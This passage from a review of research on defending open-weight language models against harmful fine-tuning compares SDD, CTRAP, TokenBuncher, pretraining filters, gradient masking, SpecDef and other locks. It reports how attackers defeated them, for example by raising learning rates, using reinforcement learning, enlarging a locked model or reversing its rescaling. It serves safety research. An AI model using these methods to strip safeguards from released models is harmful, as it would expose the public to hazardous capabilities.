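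After harmful fine-tuning, the SDD chat model's MMLU score dropped from 47.0% to 29.3%, and its score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, dropped from 33.0% to 13.8%. These losses of general ability look like the intended collapse, but the researchers don't report how the undefended model scored on these tests after the same attack. As with the careless attack on Qwen3-8B by Hossain and colleagues, part of the drop might have happened without any defence.

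SDD also makes the released model answer harmful requests with unrelated text, without saying that it is refusing. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a variant that explicitly refuses before giving the irrelevant answer. It resisted harmful fine-tuning about as well as the original version.

### CTRAP and the fixed token

Like TAR, CTRAP simulates an attack during training, but it has a term for what happens to ordinary ability afterwards. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, minimise

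L = L_align(θ) + λ · L_collapse(θ − α∇L_harm(θ)).

L_align is the usual loss on refusals and helpful answers, and λ sets the weight of the trap. The expression in brackets gives the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, with step size α. L_collapse is the average of −log p(e) over ordinary conversations, where e is a fixed token, in this case "error". It is low when the model predicts "error" whatever the context. The released model should therefore behave normally, while a model that has moved in the harmful direction should begin to repeat one word. (The paper's text and plots describe the collapse loss as rising when the trap acts, whereas under this formula it should fall.)

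In one sample answer after harmful fine-tuning, a CTRAP model responded to a question about the worst swear words with "There are no" and then repeated "error" until the end. Yi and colleagues tested three models with 100 to 500 harmful examples. The table shows the share of question-and-answer pairs that were harmful after the largest attack.

| Model, after 500 harmful examples | Ordinary alignment | CTRAP |
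|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 65.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 36.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6% | 30.7% |

On Llama 2, the protection weakened as the attack grew. Harmfulness was 2.7% after 300 examples, 12.8% after 400 and 30.7% after 500. The size of the simulated step also needed careful tuning. After an attack with 100 examples, harmfulness was 2.2% with the chosen step size, but 12.2% with a step ten times smaller and 10.5% with one ten times larger.

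These attacks were mild. Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, where the attacker supplies examples and the company controls the training. All their attacks used LoRA with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, half the lowest rate in SEAM's main tests. Someone who has downloaded the weights can choose any training method and learning rate. Yi and colleagues also didn't run a general test such as MMLU after the attacks. The repeated word shows that many answers were useless, but it is unclear how capable the Llama 2 model was when 30.7% of its answers were harmful. Zloczower and colleagues later found that longer training made both CTRAP and SDD models more harmful in every run.

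### Attacks by reinforcement learning

SEAM, SDD and CTRAP all assume that the attacker trains on written harmful answers. With reinforcement learning, the attacker needs only the requests. The model generates several answers to each request, another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that this removed refusals more effectively than ordinary harmful fine-tuning and did less damage to general ability. Such training needs varied answers, because identical answers get identical scores and leave nothing to reinforce. The paper's defence, TokenBuncher, therefore trains the model to have low entropy on harmful requests, so that it gives nearly the same safe answer every time. TAR did the opposite and raised entropy after simulated attacks. TokenBuncher also adds small random disturbances to the probabilities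 of unlikely tokens, which should grow and spoil the output as an attack makes those tokens more likely.

Across three models and four reinforcement-learning methods, TokenBuncher cut harmfulness by 52.4% on average, compared with 2.7% for RepNoise and 10.1% for CTRAP. It lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 0.3%. The defence still worked when attackers changed their settings or rewarded higher entropy. For attackers who began with ordinary harmful fine-tuning, however, Feng and colleagues relied on combining it with a defence such as SEAM.

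### Can ordinary training repair a collapsed model?

Of the three groups, only SEAM's developers tested whether further training could restore the lost ability. Wang and colleagues took a Llama 2 model that had collapsed under the attack at 10⁻⁴ and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes. They tried ordinary examples, harmful examples and an equal mixture of the two.

| Training after the collapse | Harmfulness | Zero-shot |
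|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary examples | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Harmful examples | 0.1% | 24.9% |
| Equal mixture | 0.1% | 25.8% |

The original model had scored 51.6%, so the repair failed completely. Wang and colleagues estimated that the repair took 50 times the resources of the attack, but it processed about 500 times as many examples (500,000 versus 1,000). This is the best evidence in these papers that harmful fine-tuning can do lasting damage.

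The test covered only one collapsed model and one learning rate. A different rate, a larger and more varied collection of text, or training that resembles pretraining might restore the model better. The test also began from total collapse, whereas SEAM models kept zero-shot scores of around 40% after the milder attacks and might be much easier to restore from there.

An attacker also doesn't need to repair a collapsed model, because they can start again from the original download with gentler fine-tuning. A failed repair matters most if every successful attack has to cause a collapse first. The tests of SEAM don't establish that, and the direct edit to the weights may avoid a collapse.

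Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues report trying to repair a collapsed model. CTRAP's collapse may be the shallower kind, because a model can learn to repeat "error" without losing the knowledge behind its answers. Some of CTRAP's sample answers contain several sensible words before the repetition starts. If the collapse mostly affects how the model chooses its next word, further training on ordinary text might remove it as quickly as fine-tuning removes refusals.

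### Does harmless fine-tuning set off the collapse?

A model that collapsed under harmless fine-tuning would have little value as an open release. All three groups tested for this and found no collapse. SEAM and CTRAP use the same three tasks, and the table compares their results. The SEAM figures are for Llama 2, and the CTRAP figures are averages over the three models it tested.

| Accuracy after harmless fine-tuning | Without SEAM | With SEAM | Without CTRAP | With CTRAP |
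|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 94.0% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| Sorting news by subject | 90.0% | 89.7% | 85.6% | 84.9% |
| School mathematics | 18.8% | 17.3% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

For SDD, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the defended chat model on ordinary conversations, and its MMLU score rose from 47.0% to 49.1%.

These tasks are easy cases, since film reviews and school mathematics look nothing like harmful requests. Legitimate work in medicine or security could produce gradients much closer to the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues partly tested this by fine-tuning the SEAM model with LoRA on 2,000 requests that sound dangerous but are safe. Its zero-shot score rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. In a separate test, it wrongly refused 8% of safe requests, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones. Fine-tuning on medical questions worked about as well with the defence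 (51.8%) as without it (51.2%). None of the papers tested a subject such as virology or software exploits, where legitimate and harmful training texts overlap most.

Honest users may also have some harmful text in their data without knowing it. Yi and colleagues found that a mixture of harmful and harmless examples activated CTRAP's trap gradually, but they didn't report how well the resulting models did the harmless task. The SEAM model kept a zero-shot score of about 51% even when a fifth of its training examples were harmful, so a contaminated dataset would probably not ruin an honest user's model. The same tolerance helps an attacker who mixes in ordinary text.

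## 2025: leaving hazardous knowledge out of pretraining

RepNoise, TAR and the self-destruction defences all start from a model that has already learned what its developers want to withhold. The main alternative is pretraining data filtering, in which developers remove documents about a dangerous subject before training begins. An attacker must then teach the model the subject instead of uncovering hidden knowledge. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), which reports successful attacks on TAR and SEAM, concludes that robust safety will need defences that eliminate harmful knowledge.

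Filtering can make the safeguard harder to remove, but it doesn't bind the safeguard to the model's general ability. Someone who teaches a filtered model the missing subject has no particular reason to expect that doing so will damage its other abilities.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. They wanted to keep out the specialist biology that WMDP tests. Their filter has two stages:

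1. A keyword search looks for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on such biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those it scores as hazardous.

The keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents, so the classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

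The team compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter used keywords alone and removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage richer in specialist text. The weak filter added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0%. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered ones repeated some text to reach that total.

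Neither filter visibly reduced general ability, as measured by MMLU without its biology subjects and by tests of common sense and reading. Testing whether the models lacked the hazardous knowledge was harder, because a model can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

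### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same hazardous-biology documents that had supplied the keywords. Each attack made two passes through the documents, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two attacks changed all the weights and two used LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had failed within several hundred steps. In their own tests, they compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. They left out TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train.

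Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This was the clearest sign that the knowledge was absent from those models and not merely hidden.

Ten thousand steps still takes little compute. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or $136 at $4 an hour per processor. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting suitable training text, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need.

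*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly low cost for restoring filtered knowledge in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out all viral proteins made the models much worse at predicting them, but fine-tuning on the missing families restored performance for under $80. The cost rose with model size. Recovering performance on a viral family also required data from that family, which supports the idea that restricting access to data could help.

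### Filtering words, and training against the subject

A document on a harmless subject may contain a few hazardous sentences, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens. One version of the method only excluded these tokens from the loss, while another also replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never saw them.

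With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures describe the models before any attack, and the differences were much smaller after fine-tuning. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens against placeholders as against RMU, the unlearning method that TAR had outperformed, but only 1.5 times as many against document filtering.

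In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and also trained the model to predict it poorly. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the remaining text, they took one step that raised the loss on the removed medical documents. The table shows how much medical text an attacker had to train on to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. Each model had about a billion weights.

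| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The advantage of suppression over document filtering grew from threefold in a model with 113 million weights to twentyfold in this larger model. Document filtering alone did not improve with model size. But even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and on medical questions the suppressed model's lead over the token-filtered model disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

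These counts are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two can't be compared directly. The models differ in size, and matching another model's average loss on medical prose is a different goal from answering expert questions.

O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related idea, mixing false biology into the last stage of training in the hope that an attacker would have to correct it. But the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

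### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with each question.

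The researchers note that anyone whose search tool finds such text could also read it without the model's help. This is reassuring only if the reader can understand it. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that filtered models can look up an answer but doesn't measure how well they could explain or apply a difficult paper. A more capable model might help a novice a great deal with material that was not in its training data.

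### Knowledge and disposition

Filtering suits precise knowledge that appears in few documents. A model that has never read about a specialised laboratory method is unlikely to work out its details from novels and news reports. Filtering is less suited to dispositions, such as honesty or a tendency to refuse, which concern how a model uses what it knows. Lying, for example, requires only a sense of what is true and what a listener might believe. A model can learn both from almost any text, so developers couldn't filter them out without ruining the model.

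Fine-tuning can also give a model a new disposition with little training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed refusals with ten examples, without having to teach the model any chemistry. Leaving harmful conversations out of pretraining wouldn't prevent this, because a model that can interpret requests in general can easily learn to comply with harmful ones.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction to explain why filtering toxic text has worked less well. They retested models by Maini and colleagues, who had filtered toxic and other harmful content from the training data, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the models differed from those in *Deep Ignorance* in other ways.

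Developers can still train a filtered model to refuse. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds almost equally often. They suspect that the placeholder model had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would make refusals easier to teach, but it gives no reason to think they would be harder to remove.

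### Knowledge close to useful science

The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and a classifier can identify a text's subject but not how a reader will use it. Filtering therefore tends to weaken useful related knowledge too. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in unrelated subjects. In the billion-weight model by Glarou and Jaggi, suppression raised the average loss on correct answers by 4.09 for medical questions and 0.59 for biology questions.

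Labelling errors make filtering less precise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has a precision of only 44% when set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. A more lenient setting would keep more useful science but let more hazardous text through.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

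Shilov and colleagues try to reduce the harm from such errors by keeping the hazardous text in training but controlling which weights learn from it. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as hazardous updates only the reserved weights. For text labelled as safe, the software switches those weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text that can't be confidently labelled either way updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero and releases the resulting model.

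Once the reserved weights begin to specialise, they also absorb much of the hazardous text that the labels missed. In one test, the researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then tried to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. Afterwards, it predicted Spanish only as well as a model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

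Shilov and colleagues also used their method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the model's performance on biology, compared with 325 or 350 for filtered models and 50 for RMU. The method resisted this attack about as well as filtering did, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by roughly 5%. They expect that the method, like filtering, will be vulnerable when the prompt supplies the missing information.

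Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject a separate module, so that a developer could remove any combination from one trained model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting modules gave results close to those of filtering the training data, including after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. Deletion worked better than filtering when only half of the training data had labels. In that case, models with deleted modules performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect larger attacks to recover some of the knowledge, and warn that no method may cleanly separate harmful and useful capabilities that overlap heavily.

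*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to unwanted behaviours that arise during reinforcement learning, directing them into a removable add-on. This may help a developer remove those behaviours, but it doesn't stop someone with the weights from training them back in.

All of these knowledge-removal methods require pretraining a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move knowledge within finished models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Their method, REX, adds new experts, trains them on hazardous text while the original experts train on general text, and then deletes the new ones. A light round of RMU suppresses the hazardous knowledge that remains.

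On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the experts lowered the score on the biology part of WMDP from 83.2% to 62.9%, and RMU lowered it further to 32.4%. The MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models tested, biology and health subjects made up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life sciences left out.

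| Qwen3.5 model | WMDP biology before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned after deleting the experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the experts attached, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The paper's headline result is 42.8%, but only the developer can fine-tune the model that way, because the public never receives the extra experts. The middle row applies to anyone who downloads the released base model and trains it further. In that row, the score rose by about 30 points without any life-science text, so much of the knowledge must have remained in the released weights. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had never learned the material, gained nothing from harmless fine-tuning.

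## 2025 to 2026: blocking fine-tuning altogether, and a proof of its limits

The defences described so far, from SOPHON to pretraining filters, all required developers to choose in advance what a model should not learn. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, call this unrealistic, because developers can't predict how others will adapt a released model. They and two other research groups have tried to make models resist all further training, harmful or not. This approach isn't tied to any particular safeguard, but it should preserve refusals along with the rest of the model's behaviour.

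The workshop paper *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) presented one such lock, SpecDef. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) then tested SpecDef on language and image models and proved a limit on what it and similar locks can achieve. Domenic Rosati also led the earlier work on RepNoise.

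### Why high curvature slows training

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. In a model with a single weight w and the loss ½Lw², the curvature is L and the gradient is Lw. A training step with learning rate η therefore replaces w with (1 − ηL)w. If L is 1 and η is 0.1, each step brings w 10% closer to zero, where the loss is lowest. If L is 1,000,000 and η stays at 0.1, each step multiplies w by −99,999, so the loss grows instead of falling and training diverges. Training is stable only when η is below 2/L, which is 0.000002 here.

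A real model has a different curvature in every direction, and the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for all of them. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000,000 and the direction an attacker needs has a curvature of 1. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, each step covers a millionth of the remaining distance in the attacker's direction, so halving that distance takes about 693,000 steps. The attacker may make no progress, because computers store weights with limited precision and round very small changes away. Rosati and colleagues found that many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about 10⁻⁶. A defender can therefore try to push the highest stable learning rate below that level.

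Optimisation theory gives this idea some support. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, Nesterov's accelerated method needs at most about √(2LD²/ε) steps to bring the loss within ε of its minimum, where D is the starting distance from the minimum. If L grows a millionfold, this limit grows a thousandfold. But because it is only an upper bound, a larger L doesn't prove that any particular attack will be slow, so the case for SpecDef depends on experiments.

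### Rescaling a layer without changing its output

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are these amounts. Rosati and colleagues prove that, for common types of network,

σ₁(H) ≥ c · σ₁(W),

where W is the weight matrix of one layer, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and σ₁ is the largest singular value of each. The factor c depends on the other layers and on how well their directions line up with those of W. Unless c is close to zero, a defender can raise the curvature as far as they like by raising one singular value.

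Doing this alone would ruin the model, so SpecDef adds a second layer that cancels the change. Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 1, so that it turns (3, 4) into (6, 4). Its singular values are 2 and 1. SpecDef could multiply the larger one by 1,000 and add a compensating layer that divides the first number by 1,000:

(3, 4) → (6,000, 4) → (6, 4).

The output is the same but is now far more sensitive to training. In the original layer, raising the first weight from 2 to 2.001 changes the output by 0.003. In the new pair, raising the compensating weight from 0.001 to 0.002 changes the output by 6, which is 2,000 times as much.

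In the language-model tests, SpecDef usually multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. It needs no training data, and processing ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds. Applying it to every layer can double the model's size.

Modern optimisers can handle moderate rescaling. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) rescaled a small two-matrix problem by a factor of 100. Plain gradient descent diverged at the two larger learning rates and stalled at the smallest. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, reached the solution at all three rates, though more slowly than before the rescaling. SpecDef therefore needs a very large multiplier.

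### Ten earlier defences at several learning rates

Before evaluating SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues measured how well ten earlier defences resisted relearning. They fully fine-tuned public models on 1,020 questions from the biology part of WMDP and tested them on 255 others. Fine-tuning stopped when the model scored above 60%, when its perplexity on ordinary text doubled, or after 510 steps. The table shows averages over three runs. RR is a form of circuit breaking, and ELM, GradDiff, NPO, NPO-SAM and SimNPO are unlearning methods.

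| Model | WMDP biology before attack | After attack at the lowest learning rate | Steps to pass 60% at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3.1 | 48.2% | 60.7% | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 23 |
| RR | 25.1% | 59.5% | 23 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 49.9% | 30 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 46 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% | 50 |
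| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 40.8% | 47.6% | 126 |
| SpecDef applied to ELM | 20.4% | 19.5%, diverged | Never, diverged |

The learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ (10⁻⁵ for Deep Ignorance) to 3 × 10⁻⁵. A tester who tried only the lowest rate would have concluded that TAR worked almost perfectly. But in the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, lowering the learning rate was one of the attacks that broke TAR. The best rate for an attacker evidently depends on the rest of the fine-tuning setup, so a convincing test has to cover a range of rates.

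This attack was easier than relearning biology from scientific texts, because it trained on questions from the test itself. The undefended model gained more than ten percentage points in ten steps, which suggests that some of the improvement came from learning how to answer such questions. The result for Deep Ignorance is the hardest to interpret. A model can score well above chance on these questions just by choosing the longest answer, so passing 60% after training on them doesn't show that a filtered model has recovered the knowledge that filtering removed.

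SpecDef with a multiplier of 10,000 made training diverge at all five learning rates by the first check, at step 10. The attacked models scored at about chance level or below. Before any attack, SpecDef changed no general benchmark by more than one point, even with a multiplier of a billion. Three optimisers designed to account for curvature also failed to overcome SpecDef. The most successful, Muon, still trained the model to some extent with a multiplier of 1,000 but diverged with 100,000.

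Rosati and colleagues count a diverged model as a successful defence. The collapse resembles the one that SEAM causes, but here training on any data triggers it.

### A lock that is too weak can help the attacker

SpecDef can speed up an attack when its multiplier is small, because larger gradients move the model further at each step as long as training stays stable. In a test of harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails, the undefended Llama model took 293 steps at the lowest learning rate to give harmful answers to more than 60% of requests. With a multiplier of 10,000, the runs ended after 13 steps on average. Only some had diverged, so the others must have passed the harmfulness threshold much sooner than the undefended model. The classifier sometimes marks garbled text as harmful, which may explain part of the difference. With a multiplier of a million, every run diverged and harmfulness stayed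 below 5%.

Rosati and colleagues used the same effect to turn mild rescaling into an attack. It undid most of the earlier defences at a learning rate where they had previously withstood 510 steps.

GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 20 billion weights, showed a similar threshold. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning with LoRA took 193 to 580 steps to make the model harmful, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 1,000, some runs diverged and others made the model harmful in fewer than 20 steps. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged by step 10.

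The team also tested a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity removed. It produced nudity in 32 of about 200 test images. LoRA fine-tuning raised the number to 119 without protection and to 62 with IMMA, an earlier defence for image models. With SpecDef applied to all 48 selected weight matrices and a multiplier of 10,000, the number after fine-tuning was zero. With only one matrix rescaled, it was 103.

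In another test, attackers tried to restore the style of Vincent van Gogh to a model that had lost it. They succeeded within ten epochs against IMMA but not within 50 against SpecDef, whose strongest settings led to completely black images. At two lower learning rates, the attack recovered the style from a SpecDef model with a multiplier of 10,000, but IMMA blocked it. SpecDef needed a multiplier of a million to give some protection at all five rates.

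### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows how such a lock works can weaken it as far as they like by making the model larger. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the locked model. For any whole number k, the attacker can build a model that has the same outputs, is at most about k times as large, and has no singular value above the k-th root of M. If M is 1,000,000, doubling the model's size can reduce the largest singular value to 1,000, and tripling it can reduce that value to 100. Once the singular values are low enough, ordinary fine-tuning works again.

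The resources the attacker needs grow in proportion to k, but k grows only with the logarithm of M. If the defender raises M from a million to a trillion, the attacker needs six times the size instead of three times to reach 100 again.

The researchers tried this on SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model whose safeguard failed within ten steps without a lock. They applied SpecDef to all its layers and then made the locked model trainable again by enlarging it.

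| Multiplier used by the defender | Enlargement needed to restore training |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | About 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | About 10 times |

In one of these attacks, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An ordinary gaming computer could handle that. Enlarging a 20-billion-weight model tenfold would be a serious expense for an individual, though not for a company or a government.

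The linear figure is also only an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, because the theorem gives one sufficient attack and doesn't prove that no easier attack exists. Rosati and colleagues think a much easier general attack is unlikely, but they concede that SpecDef itself is not secure against someone who recognises its compensating layers. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that an informed attacker can detect and reverse simple rescalings of this kind with negligible effort. Removing SpecDef as published could therefore take almost no effort.

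Removing the lock enlarges the model but does not change its outputs, so the attacker loses no general ability before fine-tuning begins. People who download an enlarged derivative might need more memory to run it.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to locks that work through large singular values. Rosati and colleagues extend it to every lock that slows training by raising curvature, using two assumptions. The model's inputs must be limited in size, and its activation functions, which transform numbers between layers, must not amplify changes much. Then only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, so any such lock must rely on large singular values, which an attacker can reduce. Most current networks roughly satisfy both assumptions.

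The theorem limits singular values, while the evidence that fast training returns comes from experiments. Enlarging a layer two to four times restored fast training when SpecDef had changed only that layer of a larger model. If SpecDef had changed every layer, the attacker had to enlarge the model further, because even moderate singular values compounded from one layer to the next.

Rosati and colleagues say their result rules out controlling training speed as a path to security guarantees, but they prove less than that. A defender could also slow training by placing the model in a poor local minimum or far from any harmful solution, and the proof does not cover either method. Rosati and colleagues reject both by citing earlier research, which found that such minima are rare and hard to find and that pretrained models already lie close to the solutions for most tasks. These findings are good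 reasons to doubt that either method would work.

Several kinds of defence fall outside the theorem:

- RepNoise, TAR and the unlearning methods in the table have almost the same singular values as the undefended model, so they don't work by raising curvature. Rosati and colleagues suspect that they make the loss on harmful data unusually flat, which gives the attacker very small gradients. The same paper breaks them by other means.
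- Pretraining filters rely on missing knowledge, which an attacker has to supply however fast the model trains.
- Self-destruction defences such as SEAM try to make harmful training damaging, not slow. The researchers did not test SEAM or CTRAP, because neither group had released a defended model.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* points out that attackers are likely to try methods that need no training before they try fine-tuning. SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so it does not stop someone from getting harmful answers out of the released model through clever prompting.

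For real security guarantees, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at encryption or at hardware that verifies what software is running. Either would restrict what people can do with the files, making the model less open than an ordinary open-weight release.

### Training around a hidden mask

Wang and colleagues build their lock into pretraining instead. Their method, private mask pre-training or PMP, works in three stages.

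1. During a short warm-up, the software finds the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. When this selection stops changing, it becomes the mask.
2. For the rest of pretraining, only the weights in the mask change. The other 30% still take part in every calculation, but they keep their early values.
3. The developer publishes all the weights and keeps the mask secret.

During pretraining, the trained weights adapt to the frozen ones. Someone who fine-tunes the model without the mask changes both groups, which should disrupt this adaptation. The developer can give the mask to approved users, who then fine-tune only the trained weights.

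The paper's mathematical argument for this is weak. It assumes that the loss is flat in the directions of the trained weights and curves upwards in those of the frozen weights, and concludes that a small step without the mask raises the pretraining loss on average. But the frozen weights never reached their best values, so moving them could also lower the loss, and for small steps this effect outweighs the curvature. The paper acknowledges in its proof sketch that the effect could go either way.

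Wang and colleagues tested PMP on GPT-2 and on a model with TinyLlama's design, which has about 1.1 billion weights, using a set of language-understanding tasks called GLUE. The table shows TinyLlama's accuracy before and after full fine-tuning without the mask.

| Task | Ordinary pretraining, before and after | PMP, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of a sentence | 50.7% → 83.1% | 50.8% → 76.0% |
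| Deciding whether a sentence answers a question | 50.6% → 79.4% | 50.7% → 63.8% |
| Deciding whether two questions mean the same | 36.8% → 86.5% | 38.7% → 78.2% |
| Average of all nine tests | 38.4% → 68.6% | 42.2% → 59.6% |

PMP made fine-tuning less effective on every test, and different learning rates or longer training didn't close the gap. But the model was far from "non-fine-tunable", since fine-tuning still raised its average score by 17 points, compared with 30 for the ordinary model. Approved users, who had the mask, got better results than people without it.

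The claim that PMP preserves general ability has little support. Guessing scores 50% on the first two tasks, and both models started at that level. Sakamoto and colleagues make the same objection. The models knew so little because pretraining covered only about 164 million tokens, less than one token per weight. These tests could not have detected whether PMP harms a capable model.

PMP also depends on keeping the mask secret, and any approved user could leak it. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't identify the frozen weights from their gradients, because the gradients of frozen and unfrozen weights overlap. But they assume the attacker knows neither the share of frozen weights nor how freezing affects gradients, and their paper describes both. Their plot of the overlap also leaves out gradients near zero, most of which belong to frozen weights. They did not test an attacker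 who tries to recover the mask.

None of the experiments involved refusals, hazardous knowledge or harmful fine-tuning. The idea that PMP would protect a safeguard is still untested.

### Making each training step expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tried to make each training step more demanding instead of increasing the number of steps. A model that only answers questions can discard the results of each layer once the next layer has used them. Training has to keep those results, or calculate them again, to compute gradients. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces the largest block in each layer of the model with a chain of about 140 very thin layers that imitates it. The chain has roughly as many weights as the original block, but training it takes much more memory. Because DLR-Lock doesn't rely on large singular values, the theorem by Rosati and colleagues doesn't cover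 it.

Locking the models increased the computation needed for fine-tuning. On Wikipedia text, the unlocked Qwen3-0.6B matched the locked version's best result with about a fifth of the tokens. With the repeated calculations included, the locked model needed at least 6.4 times as much computation, and for Qwen3-1.7B the figure was 13.3 times. On a simple sentiment task, however, locked models with up to 8 billion weights needed about as many steps as unlocked ones, although each step took longer. The team also fine-tuned on harmful BeaverTails answers and found similar increases, but did not check how harmful the resulting models were.

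The lock damaged the larger models before any attack. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 73.0% to 58.1%. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute this to unsuitable training data and too little training for a model of that size, and they expect developers who lock their own models to do better. Their experiment with models pretrained by the team can't confirm that expectation for MMLU, because those models scored no better than guessing even before locking.

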